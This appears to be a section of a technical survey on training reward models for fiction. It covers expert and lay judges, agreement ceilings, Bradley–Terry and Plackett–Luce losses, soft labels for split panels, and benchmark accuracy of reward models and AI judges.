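In the first condition, three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on new material. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, excluding the passages that the human writers had been asked to recreate. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human imitations, making 90 pairs. No reward model was involved, so the improvement came from imitating good books.

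For each pair of excerpts, three of the 28 writers and about 20 college-educated lay readers chose the better-written one. In a separate task, judges also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's style. The judges didn't know who had written each excerpt, and the writers never judged their own work. Altogether, the writers and 516 lay readers made 10,920 choices.

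Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which need some care. An odds ratio above 1 favours AI, but a ratio of 8 doesn't mean that judges chose AI eight times as often. The study divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If *s* is the share of choices that went to AI, these are *s*/(1 − *s*) and (1 − *s*)/*s*, so

odds ratio = (*s* / (1 − *s*))².

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means AI wins 74% of the time. The table shows all the ratios converted this way, along with the kappas.

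| Condition | Question | Experts: odds ratio (AI share) | Lay readers: odds ratio (AI share) | Kappa, experts | Kappa, lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Instructions only | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

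Before fine-tuning, the experts clearly preferred the human writing, while lay readers saw no difference in style and thought the AI excerpts were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing. The experts' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval equivalent to choosing the AI excerpts about 52% to 63% of the time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that agreement among experts increased after fine-tuning, but only agreement on quality rose, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67. Agreement on style fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54. The kappa of 0.67 is compatible with a fairly even split between human and AI excerpts because the experts usually agreed on which pairs the AI had won. Lay readers agreed with one another very little in either condition, and their weak preference for AI prose was detectable because there were so many of them.

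The experts seem to have reversed their preference partly because fine-tuning removed the habits that mark prose as AI writing. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts in the first condition and 3% in the second. In the first condition, the more confidently the detector labelled an excerpt as AI, the less likely experts were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. A reward model trained on expert labels from the first condition could do well by learning to recognise AI habits, and would then have little basis for ranking text from a newer model without them.

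The study's fine-tuned condition contains only 30 AI excerpts, each of which appears in three pairs, so a few unusually good or bad ones could affect the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that AI won on quality more often than not for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count pools 21 lay readers with three experts per pair, so it mostly reflects lay taste. A 450-word excerpt is also too short to show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

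A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), has similar results, but it isn't an independent replication because it uses the same 28 experts and 50 authors. In it, experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62% afterwards. Both figures are a little more lopsided than those in the table, as one would expect if they count the majority verdict of three judges instead of individual choices.

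The companion paper is more useful for understanding the judges' reasons. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often said that an excerpt was easier to follow or had moved them. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the whole passage.

### The accuracy ceiling

The experts' kappa of 0.41 in the first condition gives an estimate of how often a perfect reward model, trained on expert choices about quality, could match the choices of individual experts.

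If the two options are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.41 means that two experts agree on (1 + 0.41)/2, or about 70%, of pairs. Assume next that every pair is equally hard, so that each expert independently picks the consensus answer with the same probability *q*. Two experts agree when both pick it or both miss it, which gives

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = (1 + κ)/2, and so *q* = (1 + √κ)/2.

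With κ = 0.41, *q* is 0.82, so a model that always predicted the consensus would match any one expert 82% of the time. The other 18% would count as errors even though the model's predictions matched the consensus. For the lay readers, whose κ was 0.08, the same calculation gives a match rate of 64%.

A model of the consensus can therefore predict an expert's choices better than another expert can (82% against 70%), because the second expert has quirks too. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, matched their labellers' choices about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (72.6% of the time). Under the assumptions above, the ceiling would be about 84%, so the models would still have had room to improve.

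The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is false, and it makes the ceiling look higher than it is. At the opposite extreme, experts would be unanimous on 41% of pairs and evenly split on the other 59%. Two experts would still agree on about 70% of pairs, since they would agree on all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. But a perfect model would also be right only about 70% of the time, because it could do no better than chance on the hard pairs. The true ceiling is between 70% and 82%, depending on how difficulty is distributed. For InstructGPT, the range is 73% to 84%, so its reward model may have been close to the limit or more than ten points short of it.

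Experts may not choose the two options equally often either. In the first condition, they chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time. If kappa treats "human" and "AI" as its categories, chance agreement is about 61%, raw agreement is about 77%, and the estimate for equally hard pairs rises to 87%. A program that recognised AI writing and always chose the other excerpt would match the experts' choices about 73% of the time without any literary judgement. Test sets that pair human with AI writing allow this shortcut, and pairs of AI answers are a better guide to how a reward model will perform in training.

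The calculation assumes that experts depart from the consensus independently and at random. If some of them share a stable preference, a model given the expert's identity could beat the ceiling, and reward models of one person's taste are built to do this. Developers can also raise the ceiling by testing against a panel's majority choice. If each expert independently picks the consensus answer 82% of the time, the majority of three will pick it about 91% of the time.

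### Noise or taste

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all disagreement between judges as error. Some of it is, as when a tired judge skims the ending or likes a story less because the previous one was brilliant. If most disagreement is of this kind, developers should collect several verdicts on each pair and average them.

But the novelist, the teacher and the editor in the library-book example made no mistakes. They disagreed because they weighted originality and effectiveness differently, and averaging their rankings would hide the disagreement without resolving it. Two of the three experts preferred Story A to Story D, so a policy trained on the majority verdict would learn to avoid fragmented stories narrated by library books, even though the third expert preferred D.

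Researchers can test whether judges disagree because of noise or taste by showing each judge the same pairs again some weeks later. Frequent changes of preference mean the first verdicts were noisy. If judges keep their verdicts and still disagree with their colleagues, their tastes differ.

Judge response theory offers a statistical approach. It adapts the methods that testing companies use for exam questions, with judges in place of questions and creative works in place of candidates. In a simple version, the probability that judge *j* approves of work *i* is

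1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the quality of the work, *b* is the judge's severity and *a* measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good work from bad. Take a work with *θ* = 1 and two judges who both have *a* = 1. A lenient judge with *b* = 0 approves of it 73% of the time, and a strict one with *b* = 2 only 27% of the time, even though they would put all the works in the same order. A plain average of ratings treats these judges as if they disagreed. The model attributes the difference to severity, and it can also give less weight to judges with a low *a*, whose verdicts have little to do with quality.

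Severity doesn't affect a pairwise comparison, because a strict judge is equally strict with both stories. Judges still differ in sharpness, so the theory could still help developers decide whose choices to trust. But the simple version, with only one *θ* per work, assumes a single true quality that judges perceive more or less well, so it would treat an expert with consistent but unusual taste as a bad judge. To represent the teacher and the editor properly, the model would need at least two qualities per work and separate weights for each judge, and estimating those weights takes many verdicts from the same people.

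Noise and differences in taste probably both contribute to the disagreement, to different degrees in different groups. The published figures make it hard to separate the two within a panel of experts. There is stronger evidence that experts and lay readers really do differ in taste. Averaging 106 students' ratings removed most of the noise, but the averages still had a correlation of only 0.22 with the poets' ratings. In the study of fifty authors, the 19 lay readers had a kappa of 0.08, which gives the panel as a whole a reliability of about 0.62. That is not far below the 0.68 for a panel of three experts with a kappa of 0.41, yet the two groups leaned in opposite directions on quality before fine-tuning.

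### Experts or readers as the target

If experts and readers want different things, developers have to choose whom to please. Experts are more consistent, so each expert label contains more information than a lay label. Developers therefore need fewer of them, which offsets some of the higher price. But judges can be consistent and still be the wrong people to ask, as the students who rated the poems showed.

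A better argument for experts is that they notice important things that other readers miss. The lay judges of five-sentence stories gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words and lower ratings to stories with unusual content. A policy trained on their verdicts would probably learn to write longer and more ornate versions of the same few plots. A reader who saw only one of these stories might like it, but people who use a chatbot every day would see many and may eventually come to share the experts' impatience. If so, expert judgements would partly predict what ordinary readers will think once they have read more AI writing. No study described here tests this, but researchers could easily do so by asking lay readers to rate hundreds of stories instead of 14.

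The argument for trusting ordinary readers is that most fiction is written for them. In the poetry study, Kaufman and colleagues accept that a film studio may predict ticket sales better by asking novices than experts. Lay preference for AI prose also extends beyond paid judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. Master's programmes have their own fashions in writing, and someone who wants a bedtime story for a child has no obvious reason to defer to their taste.

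Experts also may not stand by the choices they make blind. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to value the process and intention behind a piece more than its surface. A reward model given only the text can't learn such a preference.

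Experts' preferences seem the better target for a tool that helps novelists revise their drafts, and ordinary readers' preferences are probably better for light entertainment. Either way, developers should keep the two sets of labels separate, because pooling them in the proportions of the fine-tuned condition, with 21 lay readers to three experts, would train the reward model on lay taste.

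## How rankings are turned into a reward model

Policy training requires a numerical score for each answer, but a ranking gives only the order of the answers. To derive scores from rankings, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score and that judges usually choose the answer with the higher one. They then train the reward model to produce the scores that make the judges' choices as probable as possible.

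### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version given by the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a positive "strength". If one story has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, a judge chooses the stronger one with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers write each strength as e^*r* and have the network produce *r*, the score. The probability that a judge prefers answer X to answer Y is then

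P(X over Y) = σ(*r*_X − *r*_Y), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

When the judge does choose X, the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(*r*_X − *r*_Y).

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to Story B, the library story told in overdue notices, and 0.4 to Story A, the one set in a gym. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that an expert will prefer B with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. If the expert chooses B, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the expert chooses A, the loss is 1.17. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the loser winning. A choice of A moves the scores more than twice as far as a choice of B, and pairs that the model already predicts correctly with confidence change the scores very little.

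The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.4, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting InstructGPT's rewards so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Because judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the loss does not constrain how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

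### Whole rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a sequence of choices in which the judge picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the items still available. With only two items, the two models are the same.

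To apply it to the four library stories, suppose the scores are 1.2 for B, 0.4 for A, −0.4 for D and −2.0 for C. These give a 69% preference in both of the pairs that split the experts two to one, and at least 83% in the four pairs on which they agreed. The strengths are 3.32, 1.49, 0.67 and 0.14. The novelist's ranking, B, A, D, C, consists of three choices:

| Stories available | Novelist's choice | Calculation | Probability |
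|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B | 3.32 / 5.62 | 59% |
| A, C, D | A | 1.49 / 2.30 | 65% |
| C, D | D | 0.67 / 0.81 | 83% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 32%, and the loss is −log 0.32, or 1.14. The same scores give the editor's ranking a probability of 18% and the teacher's 16%. If the experts ranked at random, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of about 4%.

The alternative is to split the novelist's ranking into its six pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This is simpler, but it treats the pairs as six separate observations, even though some follow from others and a single misreading can affect several. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, and 40 of them contain a cycle, such as B over A, A over D and D over B, which a ranking cannot produce.

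When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it began to memorise its training examples. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass adjusts the model on the same text up to eight times. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging the losses. The model then scores each answer only once, and a ranking of nine answers, with its 36 pairs, doesn't outweigh a ranking of four.

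In theory, fitting the whole ranking is better than splitting it into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods arrive at the right scores given enough data, but that fitting the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model gives less random error for the same number of rankings. The proof assumes that judges choose as the Plackett–Luce model describes and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

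The practical evidence is more mixed. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had an AI model rank sets of three to five images of a simulated robot arm, then trained reward models on either the whole rankings or the pairs they imply. Whole rankings did about as well as the alternatives or better, as long as the researchers picked the right number of images for each task. They also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs gave better results in practice. Having an AI model rank images of a robot arm is very different from having novelists rank stories, so developers with expert rankings should probably try both methods.

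The Plackett–Luce model also implies odd things about how people judge. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under the model, a judge who ranks a list containing several copies of the same two items would supply several independent comparisons of them. A real judge would presumably decide only once. A more serious problem for creative work is that the model assumes other stories in the set don't affect how two stories compare. With the scores above, B is always 2.2 times as likely as A to be the next choice. But if the set also contained a second story told in overdue notices, an expert might find B less original and prefer A. Splitting the ranking into pairs doesn't help, because the Bradley–Terry model also gives each story one fixed score.

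### Ties and near-ties

Neither formula allows for ties. The easiest response is to drop them, as *CREward* does by excluding tied images from its loss. Fein and colleagues similarly removed pairs of Reddit stories with close vote counts. This discards labels that are mostly noise, but also the evidence that some stories are about equally good. The reward model is never penalized for scoring two such stories far apart, and it will have to score many of them during policy training.

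Another option is to force judges to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what this does to the scores, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967 in which

P(X over Y) = e^(*r*_X) / (e^(*r*_X) + θ e^(*r*_Y)).

The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probabilities of a win for X and a win for Y. If judges choose at random whenever they would have called a tie, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit will underestimate every gap, more so when θ is larger. A true gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.72 if two equally good stories would tie a third of the time (θ = 2), and to 0.61 if they would tie half the time (θ = 3).

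These errors are modest and leave the order of the stories unchanged. Letting judges mark ties and fitting the extended formula would avoid them. Liu, Ge and Zhu report better results from training models this way, but AI models labelled the ties in their data, so the benefit with human judges is still unproven.

### Split panels

A tie is one judge's verdict that two stories are equal. In a split panel, each judge may have a clear preference, but the judges disagree. Developers commonly take a majority vote and record the result as a win. In the library example, the majority puts B above A, A above D and D above C, which is the novelist's ranking. The recorded data leaves out the teacher's and the editor's disagreements, and is the same as if the novelist had been the only judge.

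The reward model also receives the wrong idea of how much better B is than A. Two of the three experts preferred B, so a faithful model would predict a preference of about 67%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69. But if the label is simply "B wins", the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A soft label avoids this. If *s* is the share of experts who chose X and *d* is the gap *r*_X − *r*_Y, the loss becomes

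−*s* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *s*) log σ(−*d*),

which is lowest when the predicted preference equals *s*. For B against A, the two labels give these losses:

| Gap in B's favour | Predicted preference for B | Loss if recorded as a win | Loss if recorded as two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 |

A gap of 3 gives a loss close to zero with the majority label, but with the soft label the loss is higher than if the model had scored both answers equally. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, because both rank B first and count as correct. The difference matters when the policy is trained on the scores, because the reward for writing in overdue notices is then several times larger than the experts' opinions justify.

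Some developers drop split pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, leaves out examples with high disagreement. Dropping the split pairs from the library stories would remove A against B and A against D. The four remaining pairs put B above D and D above C, but all they show about A is that it belongs above C.

Soft labels are clearly better than majority votes in principle, and keeping each expert's verdict as a separate training example has the same effect. But with only three experts, the share who prefer one answer is a rough estimate of what experts in general would prefer. If experts in general were evenly divided over a pair, a panel of three would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

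Soft labels also help less than one would hope. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied HelpSteer2, with the omitted examples restored, and MultiPref, a similar dataset with four annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed substantially on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. The researchers traced most of the disagreements to differences in what people wanted, such as more or less detail, rather than to mistakes. Aesthetic taste played a part in 22% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements they examined and 14% of those from MultiPref. These datasets cover all kinds of requests, and taste would presumably play a part in a much larger share of disagreements about fiction.

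Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority votes and others on every annotator's vote. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the model trained on majority votes gave the preferred answer an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all votes. But when annotators disagreed about a pair, both models predicted a gap between the two answers similar to the gap when annotators agreed. Training on every vote seems to have made the model less confident about all pairs without helping it identify the ones people disagree about.

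One reason may be that a single score can't show how much experts disagree. A story that half the experts love and half dislike can have the same average as one they all find acceptable. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that give each answer a distribution of rewards, with a spread as well as an average. These models were better than standard reward models at identifying disputed pairs, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

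A spread shows that experts disagree but not who prefers what. For that, developers can give each expert their own parameters. Taking logarithms of Kim and Runco's formula shows how this might work:

log *C* = α log *U* + β log *O*.

Each expert's score is now a weighted sum of two properties of the story. A reward model could output several such properties for each story, without anyone specifying them in advance, and learn separate weights for each expert. In the library example, two properties and three sets of weights would reproduce all three rankings. A single score could not, because the teacher prefers D to A and the editor prefers A to D.

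However, a new expert starts with no weights. Developers also still have to decide how to turn the experts' scores into the single reward the policy needs, a decision that is built into majority voting. They can follow one expert, average the scores, or favour stories that no expert dislikes.

### A scalar head on a language model

The simplest reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its final layer turns the list into a probability for each possible next word. Developers remove that layer and substitute a "scalar head", which turns the list into a single number, the score. Training then goes as follows:

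1. The model reads the prompt and one story, and outputs a score.
2. It reads the prompt and the other story separately, and outputs another score.
3. The training program calculates the loss from the gap between the scores.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next pair.

InstructGPT's reward models worked this way. OpenAI used models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training 175-billion-parameter models was sometimes unstable.

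Developers can train the whole model or only the head. Fein and colleagues trained the whole model. *CREward* froze a model that had already learned to process images and trained only a small network on top of it. That network outputs four scores, one each for the creativity of an object's shape, material and surface texture, and one for creativity overall. Freezing most of the model leaves fewer parameters to learn, which helps when labels are scarce, but the head can only use what the frozen part already detects. For example, if the frozen part doesn't detect whether a story's ending is earned, the head can't learn to score it.

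### A written assessment before the verdict

A scalar head gives no reasons. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write, and produces an assessment before its verdict. *Rewarding Creativity*, from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the most detailed recipe for stories:

1. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations. They recorded which one was better, but not why.
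2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an assessment and a verdict for each pair, once in each order, because AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first.
3. The researchers kept the pairs for which both of Gemini's verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. About 1,400 remained.
4. They trained a smaller model to reproduce these assessments and verdicts.
5. They continued with reinforcement learning on the remaining screenwriter pairs, plus other pairs on which several AI models had agreed in both orders. The model wrote a group of assessments for each pair, and each earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

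The last step uses GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so if six of eight verdicts are correct, the average is 0.5. Training then reinforces the correct attempts by 0.5 and discourages the wrong ones by 1.5. The researchers also weighted each reward by the model's confidence, so that confident errors and hesitant correct verdicts counted three times as much as confident correct ones.

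The assessments began as Gemini's explanations of the screenwriters' choices, so they may not give the screenwriters' actual reasons, even though they read like an expert's reasoning. In the reinforcement stage, the reward depends only on the verdict, so a bad argument for the right story earns the full reward. The filter in the third step keeps only the pairs on which Gemini already agreed with the screenwriters. The pairs on which they differ, which are the main reason for hiring screenwriters, appear only in the last step, alongside labels from AI models.

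It is also unclear how much of the training data, if any, came from screenwriters. An appendix to *Rewarding Creativity* contradicts the main text by describing the preference data as annotations by AI models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

Fein and colleagues trained two models without reinforcement learning. One learned to answer with a single letter, A or B, and the other learned to write an explanation first, imitating those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model that wrote explanations was less accurate. Written reasoning may only help when training also rewards the model for reaching the right verdict.

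### Scoring alone or comparing

These generative models take both stories as input at once, whereas a model with a scalar head takes one at a time. The reward model in *UniCreative*, from the Chinese company Baidu and two universities, also compares two answers directly. It first writes criteria for the prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story or warmth and brevity for a greeting card, then picks a winner. During training, the researchers swapped the order of the two answers half the time so the model couldn't learn to favour a position.

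Scoring each answer separately takes much less compute than comparing answers in pairs. Eight attempts at a story need eight evaluations if scored separately, but 28 if every pair is compared, or 56 if the model judges each pair in both orders. Separate scores can't depend on the order in which answers are presented, and they can't form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The policy can also use them directly as rewards. A model that compares answers only picks a winner, so developers have to convert its choices into numbers, for example by counting wins.

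A Bradley–Terry model outputs single scores but learns them entirely from comparisons, so *UniCreative*'s objection that absolute scores are ambiguous without a shared reference carries less weight against it. A judge biased toward long stories can pick the longer of two as easily as it can give a long story a high score, which weakens the paper's other argument, that comparison makes it harder for a policy to earn reward through length alone.

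A better reason to compare stories is that differences are easier to see side by side. A model that reads both stories can detect that they use the same twist but only one prepares the reader for it. It also does the same task as the experts whose choices it has to predict. Circular preferences aren't always mistakes. If one expert ranks three stories B, A, D, another A, D, B and a third D, B, A, then a majority prefers B to A, A to D and D to B. Giving each story a single score can't reproduce those preferences.

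Scoring answers one at a time is the sensible default when the policy produces large batches, and comparing answers is worth the extra compute when they are close in quality. Developers can also combine the two methods, using a scalar model to discard weak attempts and a comparing model to choose among the rest.

### Adapting cheap labels to expert taste

Whatever the design, developers rarely have enough expert labels. The screenwriters' 4,000 pairs are unusually many for an expert dataset, but LitBench has more than ten times as many pairs from Reddit. A reward model with billions of parameters can memorise a few thousand labels without learning anything that applies to new stories.

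Zhu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the error in a reward model's scores grows roughly with √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features whose weights the model has to learn and *n* is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes either four times as many expert labels or a quarter as many features. The head of a medium-sized language model may have about 4,000 weights. If cheaper training had already reduced a story to ten useful properties, the expert labels would have to set only ten weights, and the same number of labels would give an error about twenty times smaller. This assumes that the ten properties capture what the experts care about.

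Developers therefore usually train the reward model in stages. They start with a language model already trained on a great deal of fiction. They first train it as a reward model on plentiful labels from crowd workers, website votes or AI models, then train it further on the expert labels, often adjusting only part of the model or making smaller updates. They set some expert labels aside for testing.

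Real systems follow this plan loosely. *Rewarding Creativity* mixes expert and machine labels in its last stage instead of using expert labels alone. *CREward* trains on 5,000 machine-labelled pairs of images and has no expert stage. *UniCreative* trains on the LitBench pairs and a set of Chinese greetings. It calls LitBench "expert-annotated", but LitBench's labels are Reddit votes.

A reward model will keep some of what it learns from cheap labels after it is trained on expert rankings. Much of this is useful, such as the ability to recognise a confused plot, but the model also keeps unwanted biases. When Fein and colleagues did not balance the lengths of winning and losing stories, their reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. A model trained on their balanced data may still favour stories with a twist or a punchline, because Reddit voters like them. Using only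 labels on which several AI models agree removes most of the pairs on which taste could differ, so the reward model learns mainly from easy cases and from preferences that the AI models share.

Expert labels can correct these habits only in the kinds of writing they cover. If all the experts' comparisons involve short stories, the model will probably keep judging poems by the crowd's standards. Those standards may also be a poor starting point, depending on the genre. Students' ratings of short stories were fairly close to those of published writers, so lay labels should be a reasonable basis for a reward model of fiction. But students' ratings of poems had little in common with poets' ratings, so for poetry the expert stage would have to undo much of what the model had learned.

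A reward model that has learned lay taste can still have high overall accuracy on expert labels, because experts and lay readers agree on many pairs. Testing it on pairs where they chose differently is more revealing. If it scores the lay readers' choice higher on most of these pairs, it is still a model of lay taste, even if the developers hired many novelists for the final stage of training.

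## How well reward models and AI judges match human choices

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of answers it did not see in training. Human judges have already picked the better answer in each pair. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives that answer the higher score, and random guessing gives 50%. Researchers can run the same test on AI judges, which are general language models prompted to choose the better text, without first training them on human choices.

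The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on who made the choices and how the researchers selected the pairs. Earlier sections introduced four papers that test how well models match human choices. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a fifth, with a test based on votes in *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. The table gives the best result on each test.

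| Test | Source of the labels | Size | Best reward model | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Quality benchmark | Experts (2,770 pairs) and website users (1,959) | 4,729 pairs | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | 1,200 pairs | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | Trained annotators | 600 pairs | 73.3% | 62.7% |
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 2,480 pairs | 78% | 73% |
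| Caption contest | Contest votes | Captions for 100 cartoons | 82.4% | 69% |
| StoryRMB | Mostly AI models, checked by people | 1,133 sets of four stories (chance is 25%) | 75.0% | 66.3% |

### Tests against expert judgement

The Writing Quality benchmark comes from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which trained reward models on edits by professional writers. The writers had improved 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words for an earlier project called LAMP. Each paragraph had quality scores from 1 to 10, one before editing and one after. The researchers trained on 1,000 of these paragraphs, treating the edited version as the better one.

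Their best model was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It reached 67.7% when trained only on which version was better, 73.4% when trained only on the scores, and 74.3% when trained on both. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score it gave rose by 0.2 with each edit, although it was trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none.

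The 74.3% is the plain average of the model's accuracy on five datasets, which differ a great deal:

| Dataset | What the pairs compare | Pairs | Reward model | AI detector | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | AI stories with each other and with human stories | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
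| LAMP test set | AI paragraphs with each other and with edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena (website users' choices) | Two AI answers | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

Pangram, the commercial detector, estimates whether an AI wrote a text and does not assess its quality. Since it gets every Synthetic Mirror pair right, that dataset mostly tests whether a model can recognise AI writing. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 68% and Pangram 56%, so the reward model has learned something about quality, but the headline figure overstates how much.

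The comparison with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, is also closer than it looks from the averages. The reward model's lead comes entirely from Synthetic Mirror and from LAMP, the project that supplied the reward model's training data. On the other three datasets, o3 did about as well or better without training on writers' edits.

*Beyond Correctness* presents WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset of text pairs in which AI wrote both texts, as in policy training. Twenty language models answered prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. Annotators scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The labels are therefore closer to expert judgement than a popular vote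 is, but they show how trained people apply a particular rubric.

The researchers also describe the pairs as matched for length, but their statistics make this doubtful. Among English texts, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the winners and 593 for the losers. No matter how the texts are paired, the differences in length must have a standard deviation of at least 1,200, so many pairs can't be close matches, and a model could gain some accuracy from length alone.

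*Beyond Correctness* emphasises how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. One reward model was right on 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs and another on 81.8%. However, nearly all the published figures for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the group contains only 11 pairs. Random guessing on 11 pairs would produce at most two or at least nine correct answers about once in fifteen attempts, so some of the largest differences between genres may be due to chance.

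Other differences are harder to dismiss. Accuracy on English fiction, which covers 15 of the 51 categories, ranged from 33.9% to 89.6% across the reward models. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 AI judges chose the text the annotators had rejected more than half the time. There seem to be only 23 pairs of English scripts, but such a consistent result suggests that the judges share a preference the annotators don't.

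### Tests against popular votes

The LitBench test set contains Reddit stories posted from January 2023 onwards, while the training pairs are all older. Fein and colleagues applied the same filters to both sets, and the filtering mattered more than the quantity of data. A small model trained on 1.03 million pairs that weren't balanced for story length levelled off at 70%. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to when the stories were posted, it levelled off at 65%. Training on the 43,827 filtered pairs gave better results than either, probably in part because the shared filters made the training pairs resemble the test pairs.

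The best trained reward models matched the human choice in 78% of the 2,480 test pairs, five points more than the best AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that many pairs, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The result shows that a reward model can learn what one community votes for, but the test contains no expert opinions, so it doesn't show whether a novelist would agree with either model.

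The same issue matters more in the caption study, because Zhou and colleagues say their model reaches expert level. Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit more than 6,000 captions. Visitors rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and the ratings produce a complete ranking. Zhou and colleagues paired captions from the top ten with captions ranked 1000 to 1009. They also built a harder test from captions ranked 30 to 39 and 300 to 309.

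GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 5,580 such pairs from 279 cartoons and tested on another 100. Five experts, including well-known cartoonists and former New Yorker cartoon editor Bob Mankoff, judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons.

| Judge | Top ten against ranks 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
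| Majority of the five experts | 84% | 66% |
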